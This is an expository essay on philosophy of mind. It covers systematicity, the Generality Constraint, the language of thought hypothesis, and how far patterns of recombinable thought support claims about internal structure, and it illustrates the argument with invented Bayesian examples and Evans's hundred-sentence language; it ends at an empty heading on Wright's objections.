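# How much internal structure evidence of compositional thought can justify

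## The combinatorial constraint and the claims built on it

People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, whether or not she does. The same pattern holds for nearly any thought. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists explain this by supposing that thoughts have parts which can be rearranged, so a mind with the parts for one of these thoughts already has the parts for the other. Some go further and hold that people think in a mental language with its own words and grammar.

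The pattern is a fact about what people can do. The parts, words and grammar are elements of theories about what happens inside people, and most of the dispute is about how much of those theories the pattern can support.

### Compositionality, systematicity, productivity and generality

A representation is anything that stands for something or has a meaning, such as a sentence, a map or, on the views at issue here, a state of a mind or brain. A compositional representation is one whose meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they combine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives an example from elementary logic. Let A stand for "Gail is tall" and B for "Alan is bald". If Gail is short and Alan is bald, then "if A then B" is true (in logic a conditional with a false first half counts as true), while "if B then A" is false because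 the same parts are arranged differently. Idioms are the usual exception. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" is not much help with "the man kicked the bucket".

Compositionality is a property of representations, while systematicity is a property of thinkers. A thinker is systematic if the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think its recombinations. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by contrast with a tourist who memorises a phrase book. The tourist could learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because one can learn any entry without the others. Native speakers' knowledge of vocabulary is like this, since plenty of people know the word "cat" and have never met "deciduous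 conifer", but their knowledge of sentences never is. Systematicity therefore links a thought only to its recombinations, so being able to think that John loves Mary does not bring with it the ability to think that whales are mammals.

Productivity is the capacity, in principle, to form unboundedly many thoughts from finite means. For example, a person can think about John's daughter, John's daughter's daughter, and so on. This is an idealisation, since memory is limited and nobody lives long enough to think infinitely many thoughts, and a sceptic can reject it. Systematicity needs no such idealisation. A mind with only the names John and Mary and the verb "loves" would be systematic but not productive, because it could think all four thoughts these allow (two of them about self-love) and no others.

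Gareth Evans proposed a related principle, the Generality Constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). As Clapp and Duhau quote it in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, the principle requires that anyone we credit with the thought that an object a has a property F also be equipped to think that a is G, for any property G they can conceive of. Evans pictured each thought as the intersection of two series, one that keeps the property and changes the object (a is F, b is F, c is F) and one that keeps the object and changes the property. In *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes*, Grzankowski (2022) gives the example that a person who can think that Sally is tall and that Mary is short can also think that Sally is short and that Mary is tall. The John and Mary example fits this scheme if "loves Mary" is treated as the property, though getting from "John loves Mary"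 to "Mary loves John" also requires a conception of loving John.

Evans qualified the constraint in two ways. It covers only properties of a suitable category for the object, so a thinker may not need to be able to think that Caesar is a prime number. He also allowed that the constraint might be an ideal that actual thought only approximates. Clapp and Duhau identify three further questions that anyone who uses the constraint must answer: what sort of ability it requires, what counts as entertaining a thought (must one grasp what would make it true?), and how many of the recombinations a thinker must manage. The constraint is hard to believe if all three answers are strict, and nearly trivial if all three are lax.

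Not every system that represents things meets the constraint. Evans contrasted thought with hearing. To work out where a sound comes from, the brain must in some sense represent the speed of sound and the distance between the ears, but nobody supposes that it can therefore represent the speed of light or the distance between other things.

Evans and Fodor agree about John and Mary but interpret the case differently. For Evans, recombination is a requirement on having thoughts at all. Lievers sets out the reasoning in *The Structure of Thoughts*. To grasp what it would be for "a is F" to be true, a thinker needs two pieces of knowledge, an idea of the object and a concept of the property. On this view, a creature that could have no other thoughts about John or about loving would not be thinking that John loves Mary. For Fodor, systematicity is a psychological regularity that needs explaining.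 Fodor and Pylyshyn can conceive of what they call a punctate mind, able to think seventy-four unrelated thoughts and nothing else, but they find it striking that nobody ever finds one. When they extend the claim to animals, they call it an empirical question and offer a bet. So a creature with persistent gaps in its repertoire would count against Fodor's regularity, but Evans could reply that the creature has no thoughts of the relevant kind.

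"Combinatorial constraint" is a convenient general name for the claim that thought is recombinable. Evans's Generality Constraint and systematicity are both versions of it. Philosophers disagree about how strong a version is true. For example, Dickie (2010) rejects Evans's version in favor of a weaker one in *The generality of particular thought*.

### The language of thought hypothesis and its parts

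The best-known explanation of the pattern is the language of thought hypothesis, according to which people think in a mental language that philosophers often call Mentalese. It is not English or any other spoken language, and introspection does not reveal it. The hypothesis's name covers several easily confused theses, which Michael Rescorla separates in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*.

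The representational theory of thought is an account of what beliefs, hopes and desires are. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes because each is an attitude towards something that can be true or false. The theory holds that to believe that John loves Mary is to stand in a certain psychological relation to a mental representation which means that John loves Mary, and to hope that he does is to stand in a different relation to the same representation. A train of thought is a causal sequence of events in which such representations occur. Fodor restricted the theory to attitudes that play a causal role. Almost everyone believes that there are no elephants on Jupiter, for example, but presumably few people had a mental representation with that meaning before the question came up.

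Compositional structure is a separate commitment, on which a complex mental representation gets its meaning from simpler constituents and their arrangement. Rescorla takes it, together with the representational theory, as the minimal form of the hypothesis. Most defenders add that some mental representations have logical form, with counterparts of "and", "not" and "all". Compositional structure doesn't require this addition, since the British empiricists, who thought of ideas largely as images, held that ideas combine without holding that they have logical form.

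Classical computation is the thesis that mental processes are in important respects like those of a Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a device that reads and rewrites symbols one step at a time under fixed mechanical rules. Fodor combined this thesis with claims about structured mental representations and about belief and desire, but these views can be held separately. Rescorla mentions Horgan and Tienson, who accept structured mental representations but think that networks of simple connected units do the computing. He also mentions Gallistel and King, who defend classical computation over compositional symbols for tasks such as animal navigation but take no stand on belief and desire.

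David Chalmers (2023), in *The computational and the representational language-of-thought hypotheses*, reduces the choice to two versions. The representational language of thought is the thesis that thoughts have compositionally structured representations. Chalmers requires the structure to be sentence-like, with at least one part that names something and another that describes it. The computational language of thought is the stronger thesis that thinking is rule-governed manipulation of such representations as symbols. His exact test for the stronger thesis, which he says differs somewhat from Rescorla's, is that the smallest items that carry meaning must also be the smallest items on which the computation operates. Many neural networks fail this test because they compute with individual units, while the representation of John, for example, may be spread over hundreds of units that have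 no meaning individually. Such a network could still have a representational language of thought. Chalmers accepts the representational version for human thought and rejects the computational one.

William of Ockham gave the first systematic account of a mental language in his *Summa Logicae* of about 1323, and the theory had a following in the late Middle Ages before philosophers lost interest in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Fodor revived it in *The Language of Thought* (1975), where he argued that the best psychological theories of the day already presupposed it. Evans's constraint followed in 1982, from work in a different area of philosophy. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn used systematicity to argue against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks, and their argument still frames the debate. The hypothesis has had another revival in the 2020s, chiefly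 through a 2023 article by Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, to which Chalmers was replying. Porot and Mandelbaum write in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2025) that defenders now treat the language of thought as a working hypothesis to test against rivals on bodies of data, and allow that there may be several such languages, in different species or in different systems of one mind.

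### Five claims about one thought

"Thought has structure" can mean at least five things. From least to most specific, they are the ability claim, the shared-state claim, the constituent claim, the operation claim and the inventory claim. The thought that John loves Mary can illustrate all of them.

According to the *ability claim*, a thinker's abilities come in recombinable families, so anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This implies nothing about how they do it, since someone who had memorised the two thoughts as separate entries would have both abilities.

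The *shared-state claim* adds that one internal state helps to cause all the abilities that involve the same element. For example, a single state in the thinker helps to cause the thoughts that John loves Mary, that Mary loves John and that John is late. Destroying that state should impair all the thoughts about John together, which would not happen to the memoriser. The state need not be part of any of those thoughts. A network could have one node for the whole thought that John loves Mary, another for the whole thought that Mary loves John, and a node for John that feeds activity into both without being part of either thought.

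The *constituent claim* is that the representation of a whole thought, such as that John loves Mary, contains or encodes representations of John, of loving and of Mary. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold the stricter version, that the whole literally contains them. When a classical machine writes "A&B" on its tape, it thereby writes an "A". Not every part is a constituent. In "Mary left and John stayed", the words "Mary left" form a constituent, but the string "left and John" doesn't, because it has no meaning of its own. The parts must also be the right ones. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider a code that builds the thought from indivisible features such as "John-agent" (John as the one who loves) and "Mary-patient" (Mary as the one he loves). The thought then has parts, but John is not one of them, and "John-agent" has no more in common with "John-patient" than with "has-a-handle".

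The *operation claim* is that mental or computational processes respond to the part structure. For example, a thinker infers "someone loves Mary" from "John loves Mary" by a procedure that would work on any thought of the same form. Structure can also exist without any process responding to it. An engineer may label a network node "A&B", and the label has parts, but the network would run the same way without the label. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore call a system classical only if the structure of its symbols causes its behaviour.

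The *inventory claim* specifies which primitives and rules the system has. A primitive is a representation not built from others in the same system. Is *loves* a primitive, or does the mind assemble it from something like *wants* and *cares for*? Does a rule combine *John*, *loves* and *Mary* in one step, or does it first form *loves Mary* and then add *John*? The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that most early versions of the hypothesis left such questions open.

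These claims are ordered roughly from least to most ambitious, but a later claim does not always entail the earlier ones. A mind might represent John's loving Mary with three parts and still be unable to represent Mary's loving John. Grzankowski makes the related point that the generality of thought does not simply follow from the language of thought hypothesis. A representational language of thought requires the constituent claim, and a computational one also requires the operation claim, but neither determines the inventory.

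### When evidence favours one structure over another

Nobody observes the parts of a thought directly. The arguments for them are inferences to the best explanation, which run from some fact to the hypothesis that would account for it better than its rivals. Bayes' rule, in the form that deals in odds, makes "better" precise. Let H1 and H2 be two hypotheses and E the evidence. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E given H1) / P(E given H2)

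The prior odds are how much more probable one takes H1 to be than H2 before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The evidence changes the odds only through the last term, the likelihood ratio. If E is much more probable under H1 than under H2, the ratio is well above 1 and the odds shift towards H1. If E is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however striking E is.

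An example with invented numbers shows how this bears on structure. The flat hypothesis is that the mind stores the thought that John loves Mary in three slots side by side, for the lover, the relation and the beloved. The nested hypothesis is that the mind first joins *loves* to *Mary* and then joins *John* to the result. A psychologist establishes that a volunteer understands "John loves Mary", then tests them on "Mary loves John", and they pass. Suppose this result has a probability of 0.95 under each hypothesis, allowing for lapses of attention. If the psychologist began with odds of 3 to 2 in favour of the flat hypothesis, the new odds are 3/2 × 0.95/0.95, which is still 3 to 2. Twenty more swaps with other names and verbs would also leave the odds unchanged, provided both hypotheses predict them equally well.

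The same result can still be informative about whether the thought has parts. On a phrase-book hypothesis, the volunteer has stored each sentence separately and may or may not have picked up the second. If the probability of a pass on that hypothesis is 0.19, the likelihood ratio against it is 0.95/0.19, or 5, for both the flat and the nested hypotheses. The test therefore gives decent support to the view that the thought has parts, but it doesn't favor either view of how they are arranged.

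To separate the flat hypothesis from the nested one, the psychologist needs a result that they predict differently. Only the nested hypothesis makes *loves Mary* a unit. Suppose volunteers who have just read "John loves Mary" are quicker with "Peter loves Mary" than with "John loves Peter", and that this result had a probability of 0.6 on the nested hypothesis and 0.2 on the flat one. The odds on the flat hypothesis then go from 3 to 2 in favour to 2 to 1 against.

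A theorist may legitimately prefer the flat hypothesis because it is simpler, but that preference belongs in the prior odds, and no number of successful swaps will turn it into evidence. The rule also compares only the hypotheses put into it. And it takes E as given, which for thought in general means assuming that people can think the recombinations.

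## Whether thought is as recombinable as the constraint says

The claim that people can think the recombinations of their thoughts rests more on argument and example than on tests. Evans and Christopher Peacocke argued for it, while Fodor mostly gave examples, such as that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and expected readers to agree. Critics have attacked both the arguments and the examples, and some doubt that the claim has a clear meaning.

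### Two arguments that thought must be general

Evans's argument depends on what it takes to have an Idea of an object. As Lievers explains it, Evans held that for every kind of object there is a general answer to what makes one object of that kind distinct from another. The answer for a particular object is its fundamental ground of difference, which for a physical object would be something like its kind together with the place it occupies at a time. To have a fundamental Idea of John is to think of him as the thing with the ground of difference he in fact has, and to have the concept of being happy is to know what it would be for any object identified this way to be happy. A thinker with fundamental Ideas of John and Mary and the concepts of being happy and being tired therefore has everything needed for all four thoughts.

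Peacocke objected that this depends on a questionable theory of identity. He saw no reason why anyone must know what ultimately distinguishes John from everything else in order to think about him. His own argument, in Lievers's summary, needs two premises. The first is that attitudes such as belief are relations to contents composed of concepts the thinker possesses. The second is that to possess a concept is to know what it is for something to be its semantic value, roughly the thing or property the concept stands for. Suppose Ann can think that John is happy. Then she knows what it is for an arbitrary object to be John and what it is for one to be happy, and she understands what combining the two concepts amounts to. If she also has a concept of Mary, she knows what it is for an object to be Mary, and she needs nothing more to know what it would be for Mary to be happy. The same steps work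 for numbers and moments in time. Lievers complains that the argument is too abstract, because Peacocke treats perception as an afterthought even though he takes our most basic concepts to depend on it.

Both arguments get their generality from the idea of an arbitrary object. A creature might be able to judge whether things near its nest are edible without grasping what it would be for a distant mountain to be edible. Evans and Peacocke can reply that such a creature lacks the concept of being edible. That may be a good way to use the word "concept", but it leaves open whether people have concepts in this sense or something less general. Grzankowski notes that theories of this kind do not derive generality from anything more basic. The theorist posits a general ability to combine concepts because the constraint requires one. Kent Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*,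 considers stipulating that nothing counts as a thought unless it recombines. The empirical question then becomes whether human beings have thoughts, rather than whether thought is systematic, and it is no easier to answer.

Dickie argues for her weaker constraint and objects to two arguments for the strong one. According to Grzankowski, she also defends a wording that covers only thinkable combinations. This makes the constraint harder to refute, but what it requires depends on who must be able to think the combinations. If it must be the particular thinker, the constraint is only the truism that a thinker can think whatever she can think. If it can be anyone, an otherwise normal person who persistently cannot think just one such combination is a counterexample.

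### Strict and loose readings

Clapp and Duhau state the constraint as a schema with a blank for each of their three questions, which concern ability, entertaining a thought and the number of recombinations. The schema covers only grammatical recombinations. Which ones are grammatical depends on the system of representation, so the constraint has no definite content until someone specifies the system.

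Evans's wording is unclear about what the elements are. He writes of properties of which the thinker has a conception, but the elements that recombine must be something the thinker has, as Clapp and Duhau point out. For Fodor the elements are mental symbols, and for Evans they are abilities, such as the ability to think of John. They could also be words, but that would make the constraint much weaker, because a person who has picked up the word "quark" can put it into many grammatical English sentences without being able to think about quarks.

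Anyone who requires a thinker to manage every recombination will want to narrow the range of recombinations that count, but anyone who requires only one has no reason to narrow it. Peter Carruthers, who wants to credit insects with concepts, requires only one.

Clapp and Duhau accuse Fodor of relying on two different senses of "grasping" a thought. His first premise is that human thought is systematic, and his second is that if thought is systematic then it is probably compositional, since compositionality would explain the pattern. The compositionality he wants concerns truth conditions, that is, what the world would have to be like for a thought to be true. The second premise therefore needs a demanding sense of "grasping", on which the thinker represents the thought's truth conditions. But in that sense the first premise has apparent exceptions. Most people know what it would be for Obama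 to have passed the health care bill, but Clapp and Duhau doubt that anyone, without any context, knows what it would be for the health care bill to have passed Obama. People do recognise "The health care bill passed Obama" as grammatical. If grasping required only that, the first premise would avoid such exceptions, but it would not support a conclusion about truth conditions.

The bill could pass Obama if a printed copy blew past him in the street, but "pass" would then mean "overtake", so this would not recombine the elements of the original thought.

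Clapp and Duhau find a different fault in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain linguistic systematicity through grammar, saying that anyone who has mastered English and accepts "John loves the girl" as a sentence must also accept "the girl loves John". This is a substantial claim about English speakers, because linguists can determine what is grammatical in English without consulting the particular speaker. A mental language has no such outside standard, since its grammar is whatever the thinker's mind accepts. Even a phrase-book mind therefore counts as systematic, because its thoughts have no parts and so no rearrangements that it could fail to think.

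Fodor and Pylyshyn's defenders can avoid this by defining the recombinations in terms of what the thoughts are about. Anyone can specify the situation in which Mary loves John without knowing how a given mind encodes that situation, and a phrase-book mind may well be unable to think of it.

### Julius Caesar and the prime numbers

"The health care bill passed Obama", with "passed" in its legislative sense, is what philosophers call a category mistake. The stock example is "Julius Caesar is a prime number". If someone can think that Caesar is a general and that seven is a prime number, an unrestricted constraint requires that they can also think that Caesar is a prime number.

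The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* mentions syntactic, semantic and pragmatic explanations of what is wrong with such sentences, and whether they are a problem for the constraint depends on which explanation is right. If the grammar of thought excludes the combination, no recombination is missing. If the combination is grammatical but has no meaning, there is a gap, and the constraint has to be restricted to allow for it. On a pragmatic explanation there is no gap, because the sentence is meaningful and presumably just false, and it sounds odd because nobody would have a reason to say it.

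Elisabeth Camp argued in 2004 that Evans should not have restricted the constraint to suitable categories. Category mistakes often have inferential roles, meaning that other claims follow from them. If Caesar is a prime number, then a prime number crossed the Rubicon, and Caesar is divisible only by himself and one. People rely on such inferences to interpret metaphors. Macbeth's line that life is a walking shadow also crosses categories, and audiences understand it partly by working out what would follow from it. Camp sees no good reason to deny that a sentence has truth conditions if people can reason from it in this way. Grzankowski likewise finds only theory-driven reasons for ruling out the thought that Churchill is prime.

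Being able to draw an inference proves little if the inference is valid by its form alone. "This gimbles" follows from "all toves gimble" and "this is a tove", but drawing that conclusion doesn't amount to having a thought about toves. Camp's case is stronger when it rests on inferences like the one about Caesar's divisors, which depends on what "prime" means.

Those who keep the restriction have to define a category without appealing to what people can think. Otherwise the restricted constraint cannot fail, since any combination people find unthinkable will count as crossing categories. Clapp and Duhau add that Fodor in particular would have trouble doing this, because an independent definition seems to require a distinction he rejects, between truths that hold by meaning alone and truths that depend on how the world is.

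### Whether English is systematic

Johnson argues that natural language isn't systematic on any natural formulation of systematicity, though most people in the debate treat it as the clearest example of a systematic system. He starts with the idea that if two words belong to the same grammatical kind, replacing one with the other in a sentence always produces another sentence. "Put" and "stow" are both transitive verbs with similar meanings, but swapping them turns "John put his gear down" into the ungrammatical "John stowed his gear down", and "John stowed his gear" into the ungrammatical "John put his gear".

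He finds similar failures for quantifiers, connectives, adjectives and nouns. We can say "The basket is full" without saying what it is full of, but we cannot just say "John is fond". Sometimes the failure depends on how a word sounds. "Alice showed Martha the book" is grammatical, but "Alice described Martha the book" is not, roughly because "describe" has its stress on the second syllable.

The natural response is that "put" and "stow" belong to different kinds after all, and that grammarians should keep dividing the kinds until the exceptions disappear. Johnson has two answers. If a kind is by definition a set of words that behave alike, then words of the same kind behave alike in every possible language, and systematicity is no longer a discovery about ours. The kinds therefore have to be ones that linguists need for other purposes, and those kinds overlap. Three cooking verbs illustrate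 the problem:

| Verb | With the meat as subject | With the cook as subject and no object |
|---|---|---|
| boil | "The meat boiled" | not possible |
| eat | not possible | "Mary ate" |
| cook | "The meat cooked" | "Mary cooked" |

Linguists can explain this pattern with two kinds of verb. "Boil" is a causative, since to boil meat is to cause it to boil, and "eat" is a verb whose object the speaker may leave out. "Cook" belongs to both kinds. Dividing the verbs into three kinds would restore interchangeability but would not explain why "cook" behaves partly like "boil" and partly like "eat". Johnson has not found a formulation that is both true and informative, though he allows that someone may yet find one.

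Johnson knows of only two reasons in the literature for believing that thought is systematic, which are that it resembles language and that its systematicity seems obvious. The first reason is no use if language isn't systematic, and the second is weak because the systematicity of language seemed obvious too. He also describes how a mental language might, like English, lack one form and offer only a near equivalent. If Sue and Peter carried the piano upstairs together, English speakers can't say "Peter is the guy who Sue and carried the piano upstairs together". They have to say "Peter is the guy who Sue carried the piano upstairs with".

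The best reply is to accept what Johnson says about grammar and deny that it matters much for thought. Anyone who can think that Alice showed Martha the book, and who knows what describing is, can think that Alice described the book to Martha. English grammar restricts only how to say it, and Johnson himself observes that some of his ungrammatical sentences have clear meanings. A claim about thought can be stated in terms of the kinds of things thought about, such as people and the relations between them, and his examples don't refute what that version says about John and Mary. The reply also helps with his example about imagination. He can imagine a small black box inside a large glass sphere but not the large sphere inside the small box. He can still think that the sphere is inside the box, if only to deny it.

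This reply makes it harder to infer structure. If a thinker can reach the same content by a roundabout construction, her ability to think it does not show that the new thought has the same arrangement of parts as the old one. Recombination may be quite reliable in what people can think about and still reveal rather little about the form of their thoughts.

### Bees, colour patches and approximate numbers

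Carruthers argues that a strict constraint would probably deny thought to most animals, and he prefers a weaker one. He uses bees as an example. A bee may be able to represent that nectar is 200 metres north of the hive and that the brood chamber is above the bee, but it may be unable to represent nectar 200 metres north of the brood chamber. Bees navigate by the sun outside the hive and by gravity and smell in the dark inside it, so they may have no way to combine the two kinds of spatial information.

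Clapp and Duhau reply that the bee does not violate the constraint. If it has two systems of representation with different grammars, the mixed representation is not grammatical in either, so the constraint does not require it. This seems right as a reading of the schema, but it makes the constraint very easy to satisfy. A mind divided into hundreds of tiny systems would fully comply as long as each system recombined its own few elements.

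Some limits on recombination fall within what looks like a single system. Grzankowski describes looking at an array of colour patches. He can see that two neighbouring patches match, and he can see a third patch further away, but he cannot see that the first and third match, because comparing them means glancing back and forth and relying on memory. He also mentions Martin Davies's imaginary creature, which has a detector for hawks diving on beetles but none for beetles diving on hawks.

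According to Grzankowski, Beck (2012) argues that analogue magnitude states violate generality as well. These are the approximate representations of number and other quantities that people share with many animals. They follow Weber's law, which says that how easily two quantities can be told apart depends on their ratio. In an invented example, an animal needs a ratio of at least 3 to 2 to tell two quantities apart. It can register that 8 is fewer than 12 and that 10 is fewer than 15. If the larger numbers are swapped, it can register that 8 is fewer than 15, but not that 10 is fewer than 12, because 12 is only 1.2 times 10.

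This failure seems different from a lapse of attention, because it comes from imprecision in the representations themselves. One could object that the animal does represent 10 as fewer than 12 but acts on that representation unreliably. Accuracy in such tasks usually declines gradually as the ratio approaches 1, and an animal just below the threshold still does better than chance. So no single ratio marks where the representation stops being available, which suggests that recombinability here is a matter of degree.

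As Clapp and Duhau describe her proposal, Camp also requires that a creature able to think something can think it independently of any particular stimulus. An animal that combines its representations quite widely could still fail this condition if it forms the combinations only when something in front of it prompts them, or only during one task, such as finding food. This condition too allows for degrees, since an animal may depend on prompts a great deal or very little.

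### A regularity with exceptions

The evidence supports the view that thoughts can be recombined, but to different degrees in different domains. People who can think that one person loves or chases another can nearly always think the reverse. Whether they can think that Caesar is a number is disputed, and recombination appears to be much more limited in some perceptual and animal systems.

Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much exceptions weaken the case for structured thought. Take two invented hypotheses about a mind. On the structured hypothesis, it builds thoughts from parts and manages any given recombination with probability 0.95. On the patchwork hypothesis, it has many separate systems that overlap a good deal, and the probability is 0.8. If it passes all of 20 independent tests, the likelihood ratio is (0.95/0.8)²⁰, or about 31 to 1 in favour of structure. If it passes 17 and fails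 3, the ratio is (0.95/0.8)¹⁷ × (0.05/0.2)³, or about 0.29, which favours the patchwork by roughly 3.4 to 1.

A defender of structure may say that structured minds also fail fairly often, because of category clashes or limited memory, and lower their expected success rate from 0.95 to 0.85. The three failures then no longer count against structure, since the ratio becomes about 1.2. But a perfect score would favour structure by only 3.4 to 1, down from 31 to 1.

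Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is the most vulnerable to exceptions, because it requires rival theories to explain why systematicity holds as a law. That requirement is hard to defend if their own theory needs ad hoc explanations for the exceptions. Evans can still deny that a thinker with lasting gaps has the relevant thoughts, but he would then have to deny it of real people as well as imagined creatures.

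The gaps can be useful evidence too. If bees combined directions freely outside the hive and freely inside it, but never across the two, that would be a good reason to think they have two systems of spatial representation rather than one.

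## From patterns of ability to shared internal states

Someone who had memorised each thought separately could pass every test of recombination, so the claim of shared internal states needs other evidence. Philosophers worked out what that evidence might be while debating whether speakers in any sense know the rules of their own grammar.

### Quine's challenge

W. V. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, asked what could make one set of rules the set that speakers really use if a different set yields exactly the same sentences. He imagined two schools in Denmark, one teaching English from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin and the other from a streamlined grammar by Otto Jespersen. He supposed that both grammars generate the same infinite set of sentences, and that the boys from the two schools end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech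 of all the boys, meaning that they describe it correctly, but each guides only the boys who were taught it. On Quine's strict use of "guide", a rule guides only people who know and can state it, so neither grammar guides native speakers.

A set of rules can fit behaviour without explaining what causes it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner, whose movements satisfy complicated equations that she doesn't need to know. Noam Chomsky and his followers claimed more than that their rules fit what speakers say. They claimed that native speakers follow one particular set of rules without being able to state it. Quine asked what would count as evidence for this. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. Asking native speakers which division is right doesn't help,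 because the linguist doesn't yet know what the question means. Quine thought the claim must have consequences for what speakers are disposed to do, beyond accepting some sentences and rejecting others. He suggested that the rules they follow might affect which inferences they draw.

Because English has infinitely many sentences, Quine took it as obvious that speakers have some systematic habit for building them, rather than learning them one at a time. His doubt was about the choice between two systematic sets of rules. King writes in *Quine and Chomsky* that the consensus is that Chomsky answered him, but King disagrees.

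### A language with one hundred sentences

Evans discussed a language with only 100 sentences in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). Each sentence combines one of ten names, *a* to *j*, with one of ten predicates, *F* to *O*. For example, *a* stands for John, *b* for Harry, *F* for being bald and *G* for being happy, so *bF* means that Harry is bald. Martin Davies took up the example in a 1987 paper subtitled "Can a 5% difference matter?"

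Three theories give the same meanings for all one hundred sentences. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a post on the blog In the Space of Reasons, sets them out. They differ in their axioms, the statements from which a theory derives everything else:

- The list theory has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. One of them states that *bF* is true if and only if Harry is bald.
- The twenty-one-axiom theory has ten axioms for names (*b* denotes Harry), ten for predicates (a thing satisfies *F* if and only if it is bald) and one for putting them together (a sentence is true if and only if the thing its name denotes satisfies its predicate).
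- The twenty-axiom theory has no separate axiom for putting words together, because each predicate axiom does that job itself. The axiom for *F* states that a name followed by *F* makes a true sentence if and only if the thing named is bald.

The five per cent in Davies's subtitle is presumably the difference between twenty axioms and twenty-one. To derive the meaning of *bF*, the list theory uses one axiom, the twenty-axiom theory uses two and the twenty-one-axiom theory uses three. Ten derivations use the axiom for *b*, and all one hundred use the separate axiom for combination.

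Evans proposed that a speaker tacitly knows a theory if she has a disposition for each expression that the theory treats separately. Someone who tacitly knows that *b* denotes Harry is disposed to react in a certain way to any sentence containing *b*. If she also tacitly knows that *F* applies to bald things, she will judge on hearing *bF* that it is true if and only if Harry is bald. Wright (1986) explains in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* that Evans meant a disposition to be an underlying state that causes the behaviour. A pattern of behaviour alone would not distinguish the theories, because both describe the same pattern. A speaker who fits the list theory has one hundred underlying states, while a speaker who fits Evans's word-by-word theory has twenty, and her reaction to any sentence depends on two of them.

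### Learning, loss and revision

The two speakers understand the same sentences in the same way, so testing their understanding will not tell them apart. What can separate them is how their understanding changes. It helps to number the sentences:

| | F (bald) | G (happy) | H | … | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a (John)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 9 |
| **b (Harry)** | 10 | 11 | 12 | … | 19 |
| **c (Mary)** | 20 | 21 | 22 | … | 29 |
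| **…** | … | … | … | … | … |
| **j** | 90 | 91 | 92 | … | 99 |

Suppose both speakers learn an eleventh name, *k*, by hearing someone explain the sentence *kF*. The speaker with a state for each word now understands ten new sentences, while the speaker with a state for each sentence understands one. There would be a similar difference in learning the language from scratch. Ten well-chosen sentences (*aF*, *bG*, *cH* and so on) contain all twenty words, so a learner who can work out what each word contributes may then understand the other ninety, while someone learning the sentences as a list would have to encounter all one hundred.

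Injury gives another test. If the word-by-word speaker loses her state for *b*, she loses the whole row from 10 to 19. If she loses her state for *G*, she loses the column 1, 11, 21 and so on to 91. If she loses both states, she loses nineteen sentences, because the row and column share number 11. The other speaker loses only one sentence for each state she loses. Ten of her states might fail together, but only 20 of the roughly 17.3 trillion possible sets of ten form a complete row or column. If every set were equally likely, the chance of losing one of those 20 would be about 1 in 866 billion.

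This kind of evidence answers part of Quine's challenge because it links a claim about internal states to something observable. But it mainly counts against the theory that lists each sentence separately, and Quine already accepted that nobody learns English that way. The choice between the theories with twenty and twenty-one axioms is closer to what Quine had in mind. To decide between those, Davies appealed to revision, which is how a speaker's understanding changes when she corrects part of it.

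Suppose the convention for combining names and predicates changes so that sentences now describe how things were yesterday, and a speaker discovers this from sentences containing *F*. If she has a separate state for combination, she corrects that state and from then on interprets all one hundred sentences in the new way. If her knowledge of how to combine words is spread over ten predicate states, correcting the one for *F* changes how she interprets only the ten sentences containing *F*. She might guess by analogy that the other predicates have changed too, so one test would not be decisive, but a lag or a series of separate corrections would favour twenty axioms over twenty-one. A teacher could test the Danish schoolboys in a similar way, by correcting one point in their English and seeing which other sentences each group changed.

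An injury could also distinguish these two speakers, because only the one with a separate state for combination could lose all one hundred sentences by losing one state. But deafness could also make either speaker suddenly unable to understand any of the sentences.

### The mirror requirement

Davies turned Evans's proposal into a general requirement, which others have called the mirror constraint. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, states it in two parts. For each proposition in the theory, the person must have a separate internal element that helps to cause the step from explicit premises to explicit conclusions. The causal pattern among these elements must also match the logical pattern of the theory. So if ten derivations use the axiom for *b*, a single state must help to cause the speaker's understanding of those ten sentences, and if all one hundred use the axiom for combination,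 a single state must be involved in all of them.

Davies saw that patterns of loss are not enough to show this. He imagined a speaker who stores the hundred meanings as separate entries in a ten-by-ten block of memory cells. The cells need two nutrients, and we can suppose that one reaches them along the rows and the other along the columns. A blockage then wipes out a whole row or column, just as if the speaker had lost a word, even though she stores the meanings as a list. A blocked artery could have the same effect in a brain that kept related entries close together. The figure of 1 in 866 billion applies only to a speaker whose losses are scattered at random. If the nutrient speaker is as likely as the word-by-word speaker to lose a row, the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

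We can still tell the two speakers apart by how they revise. Suppose both learn that *b* names Larry and not Harry. The word-by-word speaker makes one correction, while the nutrient speaker has to correct ten entries, because the nutrients keep the cells alive but have nothing to do with what the entries mean. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* raises the question of why there couldn't be an equivalent of the nutrient story for revision, and there could be. A mechanism could detect a correction in one entry and copy it along the row. It would have to identify what the ten entries have in common, so the speaker would have a shared state for *b* after all, but she would use it only for updating. When she heard *bF*, she would still look up a single entry. A quick correction across the whole row therefore shows that something shared is involved in learning, but it takes further evidence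 to show that the same thing is involved in understanding.

### Wright's objections

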